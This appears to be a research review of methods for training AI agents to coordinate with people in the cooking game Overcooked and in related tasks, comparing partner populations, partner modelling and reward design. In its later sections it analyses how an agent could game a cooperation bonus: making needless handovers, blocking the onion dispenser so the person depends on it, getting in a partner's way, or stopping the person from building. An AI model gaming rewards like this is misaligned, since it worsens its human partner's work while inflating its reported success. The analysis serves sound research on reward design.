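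Agents trained by self-play learned private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which worked very well with a copy but which no other partner understood. In the simpler kitchen with the button, the agents averaged 154 points with their copies and −55 with each other, because wrong dishes lose points. Training with varied starts raised their score with each other only to −17. Across the six new kitchens, agents trained this way scored between 54 and 230 points less with each other than with their copies. The exception was the simpler kitchen where one cook has to watch the other. Varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar partners there from 36 to 112, so lack of practice had been much of the problem.

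FCP did better with unfamiliar partners than the other methods in four of the six kitchens, but never averaged more than 46 points, or a little over two dishes. The researchers used a fairly small population for FCP and think a larger one might help.

These results support the claim that broad practice doesn't solve every coordination problem. But the new kitchens make cooperation necessary, by hiding information instead of adding a wall. A cook who can't see the recipe has to guess or rely on the one who can. The new kitchens therefore test whether agents can understand each other when they must, not whether an agent will accept help it could do without. The original Counter Circuit has an advantage for testing the latter because it hides nothing, though Gessler and colleagues count this as a fault. If an agent leaves an onion on the counter there, a limited view can't be the reason. The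 experiments with saved states and the new kitchens also involved only agents, so they can't show how either version would rank partners for people.

### Which explanation fits the agents that ignored people?

The best available clue comes from the scripted cook that only passed onions. HSP and FCP scored zero with it, but an agent that had learned to play safe would have kept cooking alone. At least for these two agents, the zeros are therefore evidence against Biswas and colleagues' explanation and for the idea that the agents did not know what to do.

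That is not certain, because the scripted cook might have blocked the agents' way, and an agent that leaves the cooking to its partner would also have scored zero. It seems unlikely that either agent was lazy with every partner, since both delivered soups when paired with their own copies, but an agent could still idle only when its partner looks busy. Recordings of these games could probably show which explanation is right. A blocked agent would keep trying to walk into its partner, a lazy one would stand clear, and a lost one might repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion.

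It is also a little surprising that HSP and FCP did so poorly, because both had trained with whole populations of simulated partners. That should have exposed them to many more situations than the ten agents in the saved-state experiment, which had trained only with copies of themselves. Perhaps hardly any of the simulated partners stood at the counter and passed onions.

COLE and MEP look more like cautious cooks, since they kept making soups beside the scripted partner, mostly without using its onions. MEP's 2.2 soups are close to half of the five it delivered with a copy of itself, roughly what one cook might make alone. COLE's 1.8 soups are well below half of the six it delivered with its own copy, so the scripted partner may also have disrupted its play. A single explanation may not cover all four agents.

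A better test would change how familiar the situation is without changing the value of passing. Researchers could retrain FCP from saved states that include onions on the central counter, with the same partners and reward, and then test it with the scripted cook again. If FCP began to cook the onions it was offered, the problem had been lack of practice. If it recovered enough to make its own soups but still ignored the offered onions, it had been both confused by the unfamiliar situation and inclined to work alone.

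Making the partners more willing to pass wouldn't separate the explanations as well, because it would both improve the odds of a successful handover and put more onions on the counter for the agent to practise with. As a test, an extra reward for useful handovers has the same drawback, whatever its merits as a remedy.

The training games could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could count how often the agent, with its hands free, came across an onion that its partner had put down, and record what it did next. If this happened thousands of times and the agent became less likely to take the onion, it had learned to leave it. If it hardly ever happened, the agent had little chance to learn whether to take the onion. In that case, saving states from games between trained agents might not help much, because agents that never pass onions would leave none on the counter.

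## Which training partners and settings produce more responsive agents?

Agents become more flexible when they train with more varied partners or learn to predict what a partner will do. Some use both pots instead of one, collide with people less, or adapt their next move to a partner's skill. But researchers haven't yet shown that any of the newer methods makes an agent more likely to cook an onion a person has put down instead of fetching its own.

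Each method changes the partners an agent practises with, what it works out about a partner during the game, or the kitchens it practises in.

### Practising with an imitation of people

The most direct remedy for agents that have trained only with copies of themselves is to train them with a model that imitates people. In a 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict people's next moves from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They then used this model to control one cook while they trained a new agent to score well with it. The agent did best when it trained first with copies of itself and then moved gradually to the human model.

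They compared this agent with a self-play agent and with one from population-based training, in which several agents practise together and altered copies of the best ones replace the worst. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained one (*p* < 0.01) was significant, though the test seems to have counted each person's five games as independent.

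The researchers also noticed differences in behaviour, which they describe as speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and would wait there for a soup while the person filled the other pot. The agent trained with the human model used both. In Coordination Ring, this agent kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

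However, the human model was poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where handovers matter most, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this limited the agent's performance in both. Unlike people, the model also couldn't learn during a game. In Cramped Room, people worked out which corner the self-play agents kept walking through and avoided it. An agent that practises with a partner that never adapts can't learn to take advantage of a partner's adaptation. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, training with the model even produced something like a lazy agent, which left most of the hard work to its partner.

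The human model may have helped simply because it played more erratically than a trained agent, which created more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should then have helped too, and it didn't. But starting practice games from more varied situations has since improved scores between agents that hadn't played together before, so the explanation is more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

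In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) make simulated partners more human without using recordings of people. The task is to land a spacecraft, with one player controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners react late, pause between actions and miss small changes in speed and tilt. These limits fall within ranges from research on human reactions and perception.

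Twenty people played the game alone so that the researchers could compare their play with the agents'. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained agents 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. The constrained agents were closer to people than the ordinary agents were on 15 of 22 measured features.

Training with more humanlike partners didn't produce a better teammate in simulation. With partners new to both agents, an agent trained with the constrained partners scored about the same as one trained with FCP. The first agent scored higher with other kinds of partner than with the kind it had trained with, while the FCP agent scored lower. But every agent scored lowest with the constrained partners, so the agent trained with them had the most room to improve with others. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people. Neither player can land the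 craft alone, so the study will show how well people and agents combine their actions, but not whether an agent accepts help it doesn't need.

### Practising with many different partners

FCP trains an agent with snapshots of other agents taken at three stages of their training. It was the first method using a population of training partners to do well in a large study with people. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and state a preference after every second game. Teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soups on average (every *p* < 0.001), and participants preferred FCP to every other agent, including one trained with a human model.

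The early snapshots were essential to these results. When the researchers trained the agent with only fully trained partners, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with partners that acted at random.

The last comparison also shows that the agent had learned to do almost all the work itself, since it still averages 8.6 soups with a partner that acts at random and can contribute very little. That is useful when a partner is struggling, but it is also what we would expect if weak partners teach an agent to cook alone.

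In Strouse and colleagues' games with people, FCP used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. FCP also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, about 35% of the game. The researchers took this as a sign of fewer collisions, which may be right, but a cook who walks the whole circuit alone also moves more than one who waits at the counter for onions. In Counter Circuit, FCP still picked up almost nothing that Biswas and colleagues' students put down, so an agent that is flexible about pots won't necessarily respond to offers.

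Later methods tried to make the partners differ in more useful ways. MEP adds a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy, where entropy measures how unpredictable an action is. If π̄ is the average of *N* partners' policies in a given situation, its entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(\pi_i)+\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)$$

The first part measures how randomly each partner acts, and the second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the partners differ from each other. Suppose two partners can each go left or right. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the entropy is 1 bit, all of which comes from the difference between them. If both choose by tossing a coin, the entropy is also 1 bit, even though they behave identically. The bonus can therefore reward randomness as well as distinct habits.

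Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how much the partners in populations of eight differed from one another. On average over the five kitchens, MEP's partners differed slightly more than FCP's (0.336 against 0.309). In the Forced Coordination kitchen, they differed less (0.200 against 0.281), and two of MEP's partners were nearly identical.

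HSP gives each partner a hidden preference for or against certain events, so a partner might like fetching onions but dislike delivering soups. The new agent has to score well with these partners without being told what they prefer. These partners may resemble people more than random partners do, because their odd behaviour is consistent.

But it matters which events partners are rewarded or penalized for. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) test agents in Overcooked with partners that have different preferences. A partner may earn 10 points for taking an onion from the dispenser or lose 20 for putting an ingredient in a pot, but it never earns or loses points for putting something on a counter or picking it up from one. None of the partners therefore has a direct preference for passing, although one that likes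 fetching onions but avoids the pots may still leave some on the counter. The list of events comes from an existing evaluation toolkit, so other studies that use it may have the same gap.

COLE and MEP both train the agent more often with partners it scores poorly with. This may help the agent learn to use what a partner offers, since a partner that only passes onions would bring low scores until the agent used them. In Biswas and colleagues' study, COLE and MEP were the only ones of the four agents that used any of the scripted cook's onions. This could easily be a coincidence, since the four agents differ in several ways. The training could also only have this effect if the training population included a partner that passes onions.

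E3T does without a population. Its partner is a copy of the agent that sometimes makes a random move:

$$\pi_{\text{partner}}=\varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{copy}}$$

where ε sets the share of random moves. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action from the last few timesteps. The random moves should leave stray onions and half-finished jobs around the kitchen, which gives the agent practice at continuing from odd situations. But they will rarely produce a partner that passes one onion after another, because that takes a long run of suitable moves. E3T's results with people don't show whether it used what they put down.

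### Working out the partner's strategy during the game

An agent trained with a varied population meets many kinds of partner, but it also needs a way to tell which kind it is playing with now. In *PECAN* (2023), an early attempt at this, the agent learns to recognise its partner's basic strategies. TALENTS sorts partners' strategies into types and keeps updating its estimate of which type it is facing. Coordination Transformers (2025) use the recent history of the game directly to choose actions that suit the partner.

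Ahmad and colleagues split the agent into two levels. A manager decides what kind of thing to do next, called a skill, and a controller chooses the individual moves. Nobody defines the skills in advance. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a partner at random from a population of trained agents and keep it for the whole game.
2. The manager, a network with memory, takes in how the game has gone so far and chooses a skill *z*.
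3. The controller chooses moves that depend on both the state of the kitchen and the current skill.
4. A third component decides when to end the skill, after which the manager chooses again.
5. The manager earns the team reward collected while its chosen skill was active. The controller earns the team reward plus a bonus for making the skills different.
6. Adjust all three components to raise their rewards, then start another game.

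Without the bonus, the skills tend to collapse into a single way of playing, and the manager's choice makes no difference. The bonus compares the controller's action probabilities under the current skill with its average over all the skills the manager might have chosen:

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,\pi_{\text{lo}}(a\mid s,z)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{z'}\pi_{\text{hi}}(z'\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{lo}}(a\mid s,z')\right]$$

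Here π<sub>hi</sub> is the manager's policy and π<sub>lo</sub> is the controller's. The calculation is the same as for Jaques and colleagues' measure of influence, except that the skill replaces the other player's action. Suppose the manager is equally likely to choose either of two skills. If one always sends the agent towards the dispenser and the other always sends it towards the counter, the bonus is 1 bit. If both always send it towards the dispenser, the bonus is zero.

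Ahmad and colleagues argue that the skills relate to the partner because the agent starts training clumsy, while its partner is already competent, so the partner causes most of what happens in the kitchen. The manager should therefore learn to base its choices on what the partner does.

The bonus only rewards skills for being different from each other. An agent that learned to walk clockwise and anticlockwise would satisfy it as well as one that learned to fetch onions and to collect them from the counter. Learning to collect a partner's onions, and doing so when the partner starts passing them, still depends on the team reward and on having encountered partners that pass.

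Ahmad and colleagues tested the agent with unfamiliar agents, a human proxy and real people, and report that it outperformed its rivals with all three. They also analysed which skills it used and conclude that they were varied and specialised. A more telling test of whether the agent responds to offers would be to have a partner start passing onions halfway through a game and see whether the agent changes skill.

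### Partners that avoid certain situations

Kang and colleagues create varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states of the game, a method called state blocking. In a corridor kitchen, for example, a pair that loses points for using one stretch of the corridor has to find another way of working. If *S̃* is the set of blocked states and α the size of the penalty, the partner's reward becomes

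$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\alpha\,\mathbb 1[s_{t+1}\in\tilde S]$$

where the last term is 1 if the game has just entered a blocked state and 0 otherwise. In practice, the penalty grows smoothly as the game gets close to a blocked state. The kitchen itself doesn't change.

The method trains two policies side by side. The first is given the blocked states and learns to score well while avoiding them. The second, which becomes the finished agent, plays about half its training games with a copy of itself and half with the first policy, without being given the states that partner is avoiding.

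Some blocks would make a partner almost useless, such as one on picking up plates. The researchers therefore estimate how much each block lowers the expected score, written Δ*V*, and choose blocks with probability

$$P(\tilde s)\propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s)}$$

β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all blocks are equally likely at first and the most damaging ones later become rare. If one block lowers the score by 3 points more than another, the method chooses it only about 5% as often once β reaches 1. This protects the agent from useless partners, but it may also remove partners that can do only part of the job and need someone else to do the rest, as a person who only passes onions would.

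State blocking works very well in a task where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals. Self-play agents averaged 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other training runs. With unfamiliar partners, FCP agents averaged 236 and agents trained with state blocking averaged 957. The state-blocking agents also practised with some random moves and learned to predict their partners' actions, as E3T agents do, so state blocking may not explain all of the improvement. It could still be the main reason, since E3T had both features and scored 131.

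This task tests whether an agent can notice where the others are going and choose a free goal, which is much like giving way in a corridor. That fits the study with 40 people, in which the agent had the fewest collisions per delivery. Neither result shows whether the agent would use something its partner had prepared for it.

### New partners in new kitchens

Zhang and colleagues combine FCP's varied partners with the varied kitchens of Cross-Environment Cooperation in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train several self-play agents in a huge range of generated kitchens and save snapshots of each. They then train a new agent with these snapshots as partners, again in many kitchens.

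Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues' main addition is to make the agent predict the next state of the game as well as play it. If *S*(π, π<sub>*p*</sub>, *m*) is the score of the agent and partner *p* in kitchen *m*, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{m\sim M,\;\pi_p\sim P}\big[S(\pi,\pi_p,m)\big]-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$$

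where the prediction loss, 𝓛<sub>pred</sub>, is larger when the next state surprises the agent, and λ sets how much that counts. The agent knows its own action, so to predict the next state well it has to anticipate what its partner will do.

The researchers first tested CECP in a simple game where two agents have to meet at one of two places. When both the partner and the places were new, an agent trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation scored about half as much as CECP. In Overcooked, CECP also scored higher than six other methods when paired with unfamiliar partners in kitchens it had never trained in. Removing the prediction task lowered its scores with unfamiliar partners.

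They then had 73 people play in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents. CECP scored highest, and people also rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating. An agent can therefore be easier to work with without scoring lower, although Jha and colleagues' results might have suggested otherwise. However, the study didn't include E3T, the agent that had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation.

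Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent could predict its partner's moves. They inferred each predicted move (up, down, left, right or staying put) by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the agent's predicted next state. The predictions were better than chance for both simulated partners and people. They were more accurate in games where the team scored well, perhaps because skilled players are more predictable.

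Beating chance may not be hard with people, because Strouse and colleagues found that they spend most of a game without moving. If chance means one in five, an agent could beat it by always predicting that the person will stay put. The test also measures only position, so it treats putting an onion on the counter the same as standing idle, and an agent could do well without anticipating any of the person's offers.

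A second test gives stronger evidence that CECP responds to its partner. The researchers compared the agent's actions in states it had reached many times with partners from early, middle and late in training. In all five kitchens, its actions differed between partners by more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.001).

In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion beside a pot that already has one, while a pot further away has two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, apparently because the partner is likely to add the third. With an unskilled partner, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself.

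The agent is adapting here, but to how much it can rely on its partner. It might treat someone who stands at the counter and never cooks as unskilled, and then do more of the cooking itself with its own onions. Zhang and colleagues can already read the agent's estimate of its partner's skill from its internal state, and for human partners this estimate loosely matched how experienced they said they were. Running the same analysis with a scripted cook that only passes onions would show how skilled the agent estimates such a partner to be.

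### When the partner is out of sight

Yang and colleagues limit each player's view to the nearby squares, so the agent often loses sight of its partner. Their agent continually estimates where its partner is and what that partner is likely to do now and later in the game. During training, the researchers correct these estimates using the partner's true position and actions, but in a real game the agent has only what it can see and remember. It practises with partners created by a model that learned from recordings of 24 trained agents.

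Sixty-six people played a burrito-making game for two minutes with this agent and with each of two others, GAMMA and GOAT, which were also trained with generated partners. Teams averaged 476 points with the new agent, 356 with GAMMA and 370 with GOAT, and 48 of the 66 people ranked the new agent first. They rated its adaptability 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.3 for GAMMA and 3.1 for GOAT.

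To test whether the agent used its estimates of its partner, the researchers switched off only those estimates. The agent's choice of action barely changed when the partner was in view, changed more just after the partner disappeared, and changed less than that once the partner had been gone for a long time. Switching off the estimates also lowered the score most with partners that were out of sight most often. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent acts on what it has inferred about its partner, though it comes from games with simulated partners.

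The results for individual kitchens hint that the agent's advantage comes more from keeping out of its partner's way than from working with it. Its clearest gains came where the cooks had to get around each other. In a ring-shaped kitchen with a narrow shared corridor, it averaged 126 points, against 77 for the best rival. It had no demonstrated advantage in the kitchen where nobody could finish a burrito alone and the cooks had to hand things over. It averaged 25.4 points there, against 24.0, and the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. That kitchen also made it hard for players to see each other, which may have held every agent back.

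When Yang and colleagues trained the agents with a full view of an open kitchen, their own agents averaged 256 points and GAMMA's averaged 143. Guessing where a hidden partner is can't explain the whole advantage, so predicting what the partner would do, or practising with better partners, must have mattered too.

Adding prediction doesn't always improve an agent, however. When the researchers made GAMMA predict its partner's location and action as an extra task, its average in the same kitchen with a limited view fell from 163 to 89. In their own agent, a separate network makes the predictions and passes them to the part that chooses actions. Zhang and colleagues did improve their agent by training a single shared network both to predict and to play. The games, the prediction tasks and the weight given to prediction all differed, so it isn't clear why one attempt worked and the other didn't.

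### What each method has been tested for

Biswas and colleagues published figures for how many of people's offers the agent used with FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, none of which they developed. No such figures have been published for the other methods in the table. Researchers could probably make the same count from the recordings of newer studies in Counter Circuit, including Zhang and colleagues' games with people.

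| Method | What it changes | Evidence with people | Measured beyond score and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model (Carroll and colleagues) | The partner imitates recorded play | 60 people; higher scores than two rivals overall | Informal observations of pots and routes |
| FCP (Strouse and colleagues) | Partners have different habits and skill levels | 114 people; highest score and most preferred | Movement and pot use; in Biswas and colleagues' study, 2% of offers used in Counter Circuit |
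| MEP, HSP and COLE | Partners behave more variedly, have hidden preferences, or are hard to work with | Biswas and colleagues' students | Handovers; 18%, 19% and 30% of offers used in Counter Circuit |
| E3T | The partner is a copy that sometimes moves at random | 80 people; higher score but lower ratings than Cross-Environment Cooperation | Collisions |
| Human limits (Simmons and colleagues) | Partners react late and miss small changes | 20 people playing alone; none yet with the agents | How closely the simulated partners resemble people |
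| TALENTS | The agent estimates its partner's type of strategy | 119 people; higher scores than two rivals | No count of offers used |
| Action disentanglement (Ahmad and colleagues) | The agent learns distinct skills and switches between them | Tested with people; outperformed its rivals | Which skills the agent used |
| State blocking (Kang and colleagues) | Partners avoid certain situations | 40 people | Collisions per delivery |
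| CECP (Zhang and colleagues) | Both partners and kitchens vary, and the agent predicts the next state | 73 people; highest score and best rating for adaptability | Prediction of the partner's moves; changes of action with a simulated partner's skill |
| Limited view (Yang and colleagues) | The agent estimates where its partner is and what it will do | 66 people; highest score, ranked first by 48 | Effect of switching off the estimates, with simulated partners |

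## Can cooperation be rewarded directly?

If agents trained on the team's score don't learn to use what a partner puts down, researchers can reward them for it. Biswas and colleagues tried this with new versions of FCP, MEP and HSP. They changed the training reward to

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

Here *r*<sub>task</sub> is the usual reward for soups, *r*<sub>teaming</sub> measures useful handovers, and α sets how much the handovers count. They set α to 0.3 and trained each agent for 5 million timesteps. They also trained a version that learned from the task reward alone.

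The number of useful handovers rose during training for all three agents when they received the added reward, but hardly changed without it. The task reward was about the same either way, so the agents apparently learned to exchange more items without serving fewer soups.

The researchers call these experiments preliminary. They report training curves, but no games pairing the retrained agents with people or with the scripted cook that only passes onions. The curves show that agents get better at what they are rewarded for when playing with their training partners. Handovers count in both directions, so an agent could have raised its total by leaving onions for its partners while still ignoring the onions they left for it.

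The training was also short, at 5 million timesteps. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agents had 100 million timesteps of fine-tuning in a single kitchen. The equal scores don't rule out a gap after longer training.

It's hard to judge the size of the bonus, because the paper doesn't state how many points a soup or a handover earned in training. Suppose a soup earned 20 points and each handover *b* points. In the earlier invented example, an agent that passes onions delivers five soups if its partner picks them up and one if not, while cooking alone delivers three. Five soups contain 15 passed onions, so passing pays when

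$$100p+20(1-p)+15bp>60,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{40}{80+15b}$$

A bonus of 0.3 points per handover lowers the share of partners who must be willing to pick up handovers only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it below 30% would require a bonus of more than 3.5 points.

A small bonus could influence the agent on the other side of the counter much more. Taking a partner's onion is about as easy as fetching one from the dispenser, so a bonus of 0.3 points might be enough to make the agent take the partner's. But it can learn to do this only if its training partners leave onions on the counter.

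### How an agent could game the bonus

Suppose two cooks who work separately deliver ten soups, for 200 points. They could instead pass everything over the counter, even when carrying it would be quicker. Each soup would then involve five handovers (three onions, an empty dish and the finished soup), but the pair would have time for only eight soups. With a bonus of 2 points per handover, they would earn

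$$8\times(20+5\times2)=240$$

points. The team serves two fewer soups and the agent's reward goes up by 40.

Biswas and colleagues' definition of a useful handover limits this kind of waste. Its goal-reaching test requires the item to end up in a served soup. Its non-looping test requires that the giver never gets the item back in the same state, and that the receiver hadn't already had it in that state. Without these tests, two cooks could pass one onion back and forth for a whole game without serving any soup. At two timesteps a pass, a 400-timestep game would allow 200 passes, worth 400 points.

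With the tests, each soup can earn the bonus at most five times. The largest share of its soups that a team could give up without lowering its total reward is therefore

$$\frac{5b}{20+5b}$$

or a third if *b* is 2, and 7% if *b* is 0.3. A small bonus can do only limited damage to the score, which may be one reason Biswas and colleagues saw so little change in it.

However, the tests can't measure whether a handover was worth making. An agent would still earn the bonus by using some tricks, and it would get no bonus for one kind of real help.

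| What the agent does | Does it earn the bonus? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the same onion back and forth | No | The onion returns to the giver unchanged |
| Passes onions that nobody cooks | No | They never reach a served soup |
| Stands beside a pot but puts its onion on the counter for its partner to add | Yes | The onion changes hands once and ends up in a soup |
| Blocks the only onion dispenser and passes onions out from there | Yes | The person has to use them |
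| Drops items in awkward places for the person to collect | Yes, if they end up in a soup | The count ignores who adapted to whom |
| Holds an item while its partner is busy, then gives it back | No | The item returns to the giver unchanged |

Blocking the dispenser is the most worrying of these, because it turns a kitchen where cooperation is optional into one where it is required. The agent would raise the handover count while making the person's game worse.

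Biswas and colleagues discuss the problem in the last row using an imagined search-and-rescue task. A nurse hands over a medical kit to free up space, then gets it back and uses it to treat a victim. They suggest adding a label to the kit's state, such as "passed-temporarily", so that the exchange can count. But if every pass changed the label, passing the kit back and forth would earn the bonus again. Someone would have to decide which temporary passes were useful, which is what the measure was supposed to do.

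A researcher could reward the agent only for taking what its partner puts down. That would target the behaviour missing in Counter Circuit, and blocking the dispenser would no longer earn a reward. But the agent might then wait at the counter and leave all the fetching to the person.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers have long added extra rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) mention its use in teaching a robot to press keys and an agent to ride a bicycle. Such rewards can easily backfire. Slides for a Brown University course (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns extra reward for getting the ball. If it touches the ball often enough, those rewards can outweigh the reward for scoring.

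Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. It starts with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the game. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is the change in that number, adjusted for discounting:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a game of *T* timesteps, everything in between cancels out:

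$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at the end of every game, the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Adding this reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

For example, Φ could increase as an onion gets closer to a pot. Passing the onion over the counter would increase Φ sooner than carrying it round the corridor, which could help an agent discover passing. Taking the onion back would cancel the gain.

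A bonus for each handover isn't potential-based. Suppose an agent can get an onion from the dispenser or from its partner, and the kitchen is in the same state either way once the onion is in the pot. If both routes start from the same state and take the same time, a potential-based reward must give them the same total, but the handover bonus gives more to the route through the partner.

The bonus would still fail if the state included the number of past handovers. If Φ were *b* times that number, the agent would receive *b* points at each handover, but it would lose all of these points at the end of the game, when Φ would have to return to zero.

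*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the condition is necessary. Without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward. But a small handover bonus could still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular kitchen.

The guarantee also makes potential-based rewards less useful for teamwork. If an agent's training partners rarely pick up onions and its best policy is to cook alone, a potential-based reward won't change that. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that when agents learn together, these rewards don't change a game's Nash equilibria, the arrangements in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. So if cooking separately was an equilibrium before the reward was added, it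 remains one afterward.

However, their experiments show that these rewards affect what agents try during learning, and so can change which arrangement they settle on. That could help two cooks who would score more by passing but would otherwise never discover it. To make an agent cooperate when cooperating wouldn't raise the score, a researcher needs a reward that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Rewarding influence over a partner

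The influence measure from Jaques and colleagues began as a training reward. At each timestep, an agent receives

$$r=\alpha e+\beta c$$

where *e* is its ordinary reward from the game, *c* is how much its action changed what the other agents were likely to do, and α and β weight the two. To calculate *c*, agents in the first experiment had access to the others' policies. In a later one, each agent learned to predict the others' actions from watching them, and earned the influence reward only for agents it could see.

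The researchers tested the reward in two games where agents collect apples for themselves but the group does better if they cooperate. Agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more in total than ordinary agents. In one game, an agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their view.

But an agent could earn this reward without helping, for example by blocking a corridor. The reward is also for affecting what the person does, while the problem in Counter Circuit was that the agents didn't respond to people. An agent could earn a high reward while ignoring everything the person offers.

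Jaques and colleagues partly answer the first problem. In another experiment, agents could send each other messages, and the influence reward applied only to these messages. Listeners could ignore the messages and learned how to act from their ordinary reward alone, so a message should change their plans only if it was useful. Agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. The researchers warn that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that those who send unreliable messages lose their influence.

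An onion on a counter is a little like one of these messages, because a person can ignore it. Rewarding only influence that a partner is free to ignore would exclude blocking the corridor, but someone would have to specify which actions count. All these experiments involved only agents, each with its own score, so they don't show how the reward would affect an agent that shares a kitchen with a person.

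### Making the person's goal the reward

An Overcooked agent knows from the start that the team needs onion soup. It can pursue that goal without paying any attention to its partner. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person and the agent share a reward that depends on a goal θ, but only the person knows what θ is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the pair's expected return as

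$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The person's policy, π<sub>*H*</sub>, can depend on θ, but the agent's policy, π<sub>*R*</sub>, can depend only on what has happened so far, including the person's actions. Watching the person therefore helps the agent earn reward, because those actions contain information about the goal.

The researchers tested this in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. They build in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each mistake. If the agent has a probability *q* of being right, acting earns 2*q* − 1 points on average, so it should act only when *q* is above 0.5. If it has a 40% chance of placing a block correctly, placing it loses 0.2 points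 on average. If watching the person raises that chance to 90%, placing the same block gains 0.8 points on average.

Even with this reward, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO produced a useless assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, which is a version of the lazy agent problem.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network with a memory predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The agent uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions, and chooses one that should bring the house closer to the predicted goal. After each batch of games, the network learns from the true goals, the person's actual moves and the results of the simulations.

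These are the averages for 1,000 games with a simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | None |
| PPO with the shared reward | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero and the first version of PPO had the same reward, so the difference between them comes from how they learned. A reward that favours paying attention to a partner doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to do it.

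The best version of PPO earned reward only for its own actions, with some extra training on placing the right blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded this way might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. An agent that blocks the onion dispenser to create more handovers poses the same danger.

Training also requires a realistic simulated person. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 games, and combined a model that imitates them with one that plans ahead. The combined model completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, while people completed 80%. Assistants trained with simulated people that only maximised their reward did worst.

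Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and an experienced human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (*p* < 0.05, one-sided test). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human.

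Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them. The agents in Counter Circuit lacked this kind of responsiveness, and AssistanceZero showed it even though people could have built the house without any help. But the study is small, and the researchers describe the corrections without counting how often the agent responded to them.

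### Choosing what to reward in an optional task

| | Teaming reward | Influence reward | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Handovers that end up in the finished product | Changes in what the partner is likely to do | Progress towards a goal that only the person knows |
| What training requires | A description of what each action needs and changes, and of the goal | A way to predict the partner's responses, but no description of the task | A set of possible goals, a way to score progress towards each, and a realistic simulated person |
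| How an agent could game it | By making needless handovers or making itself the only supplier | By getting in the way | By exploiting unrealistic habits in the simulated person |
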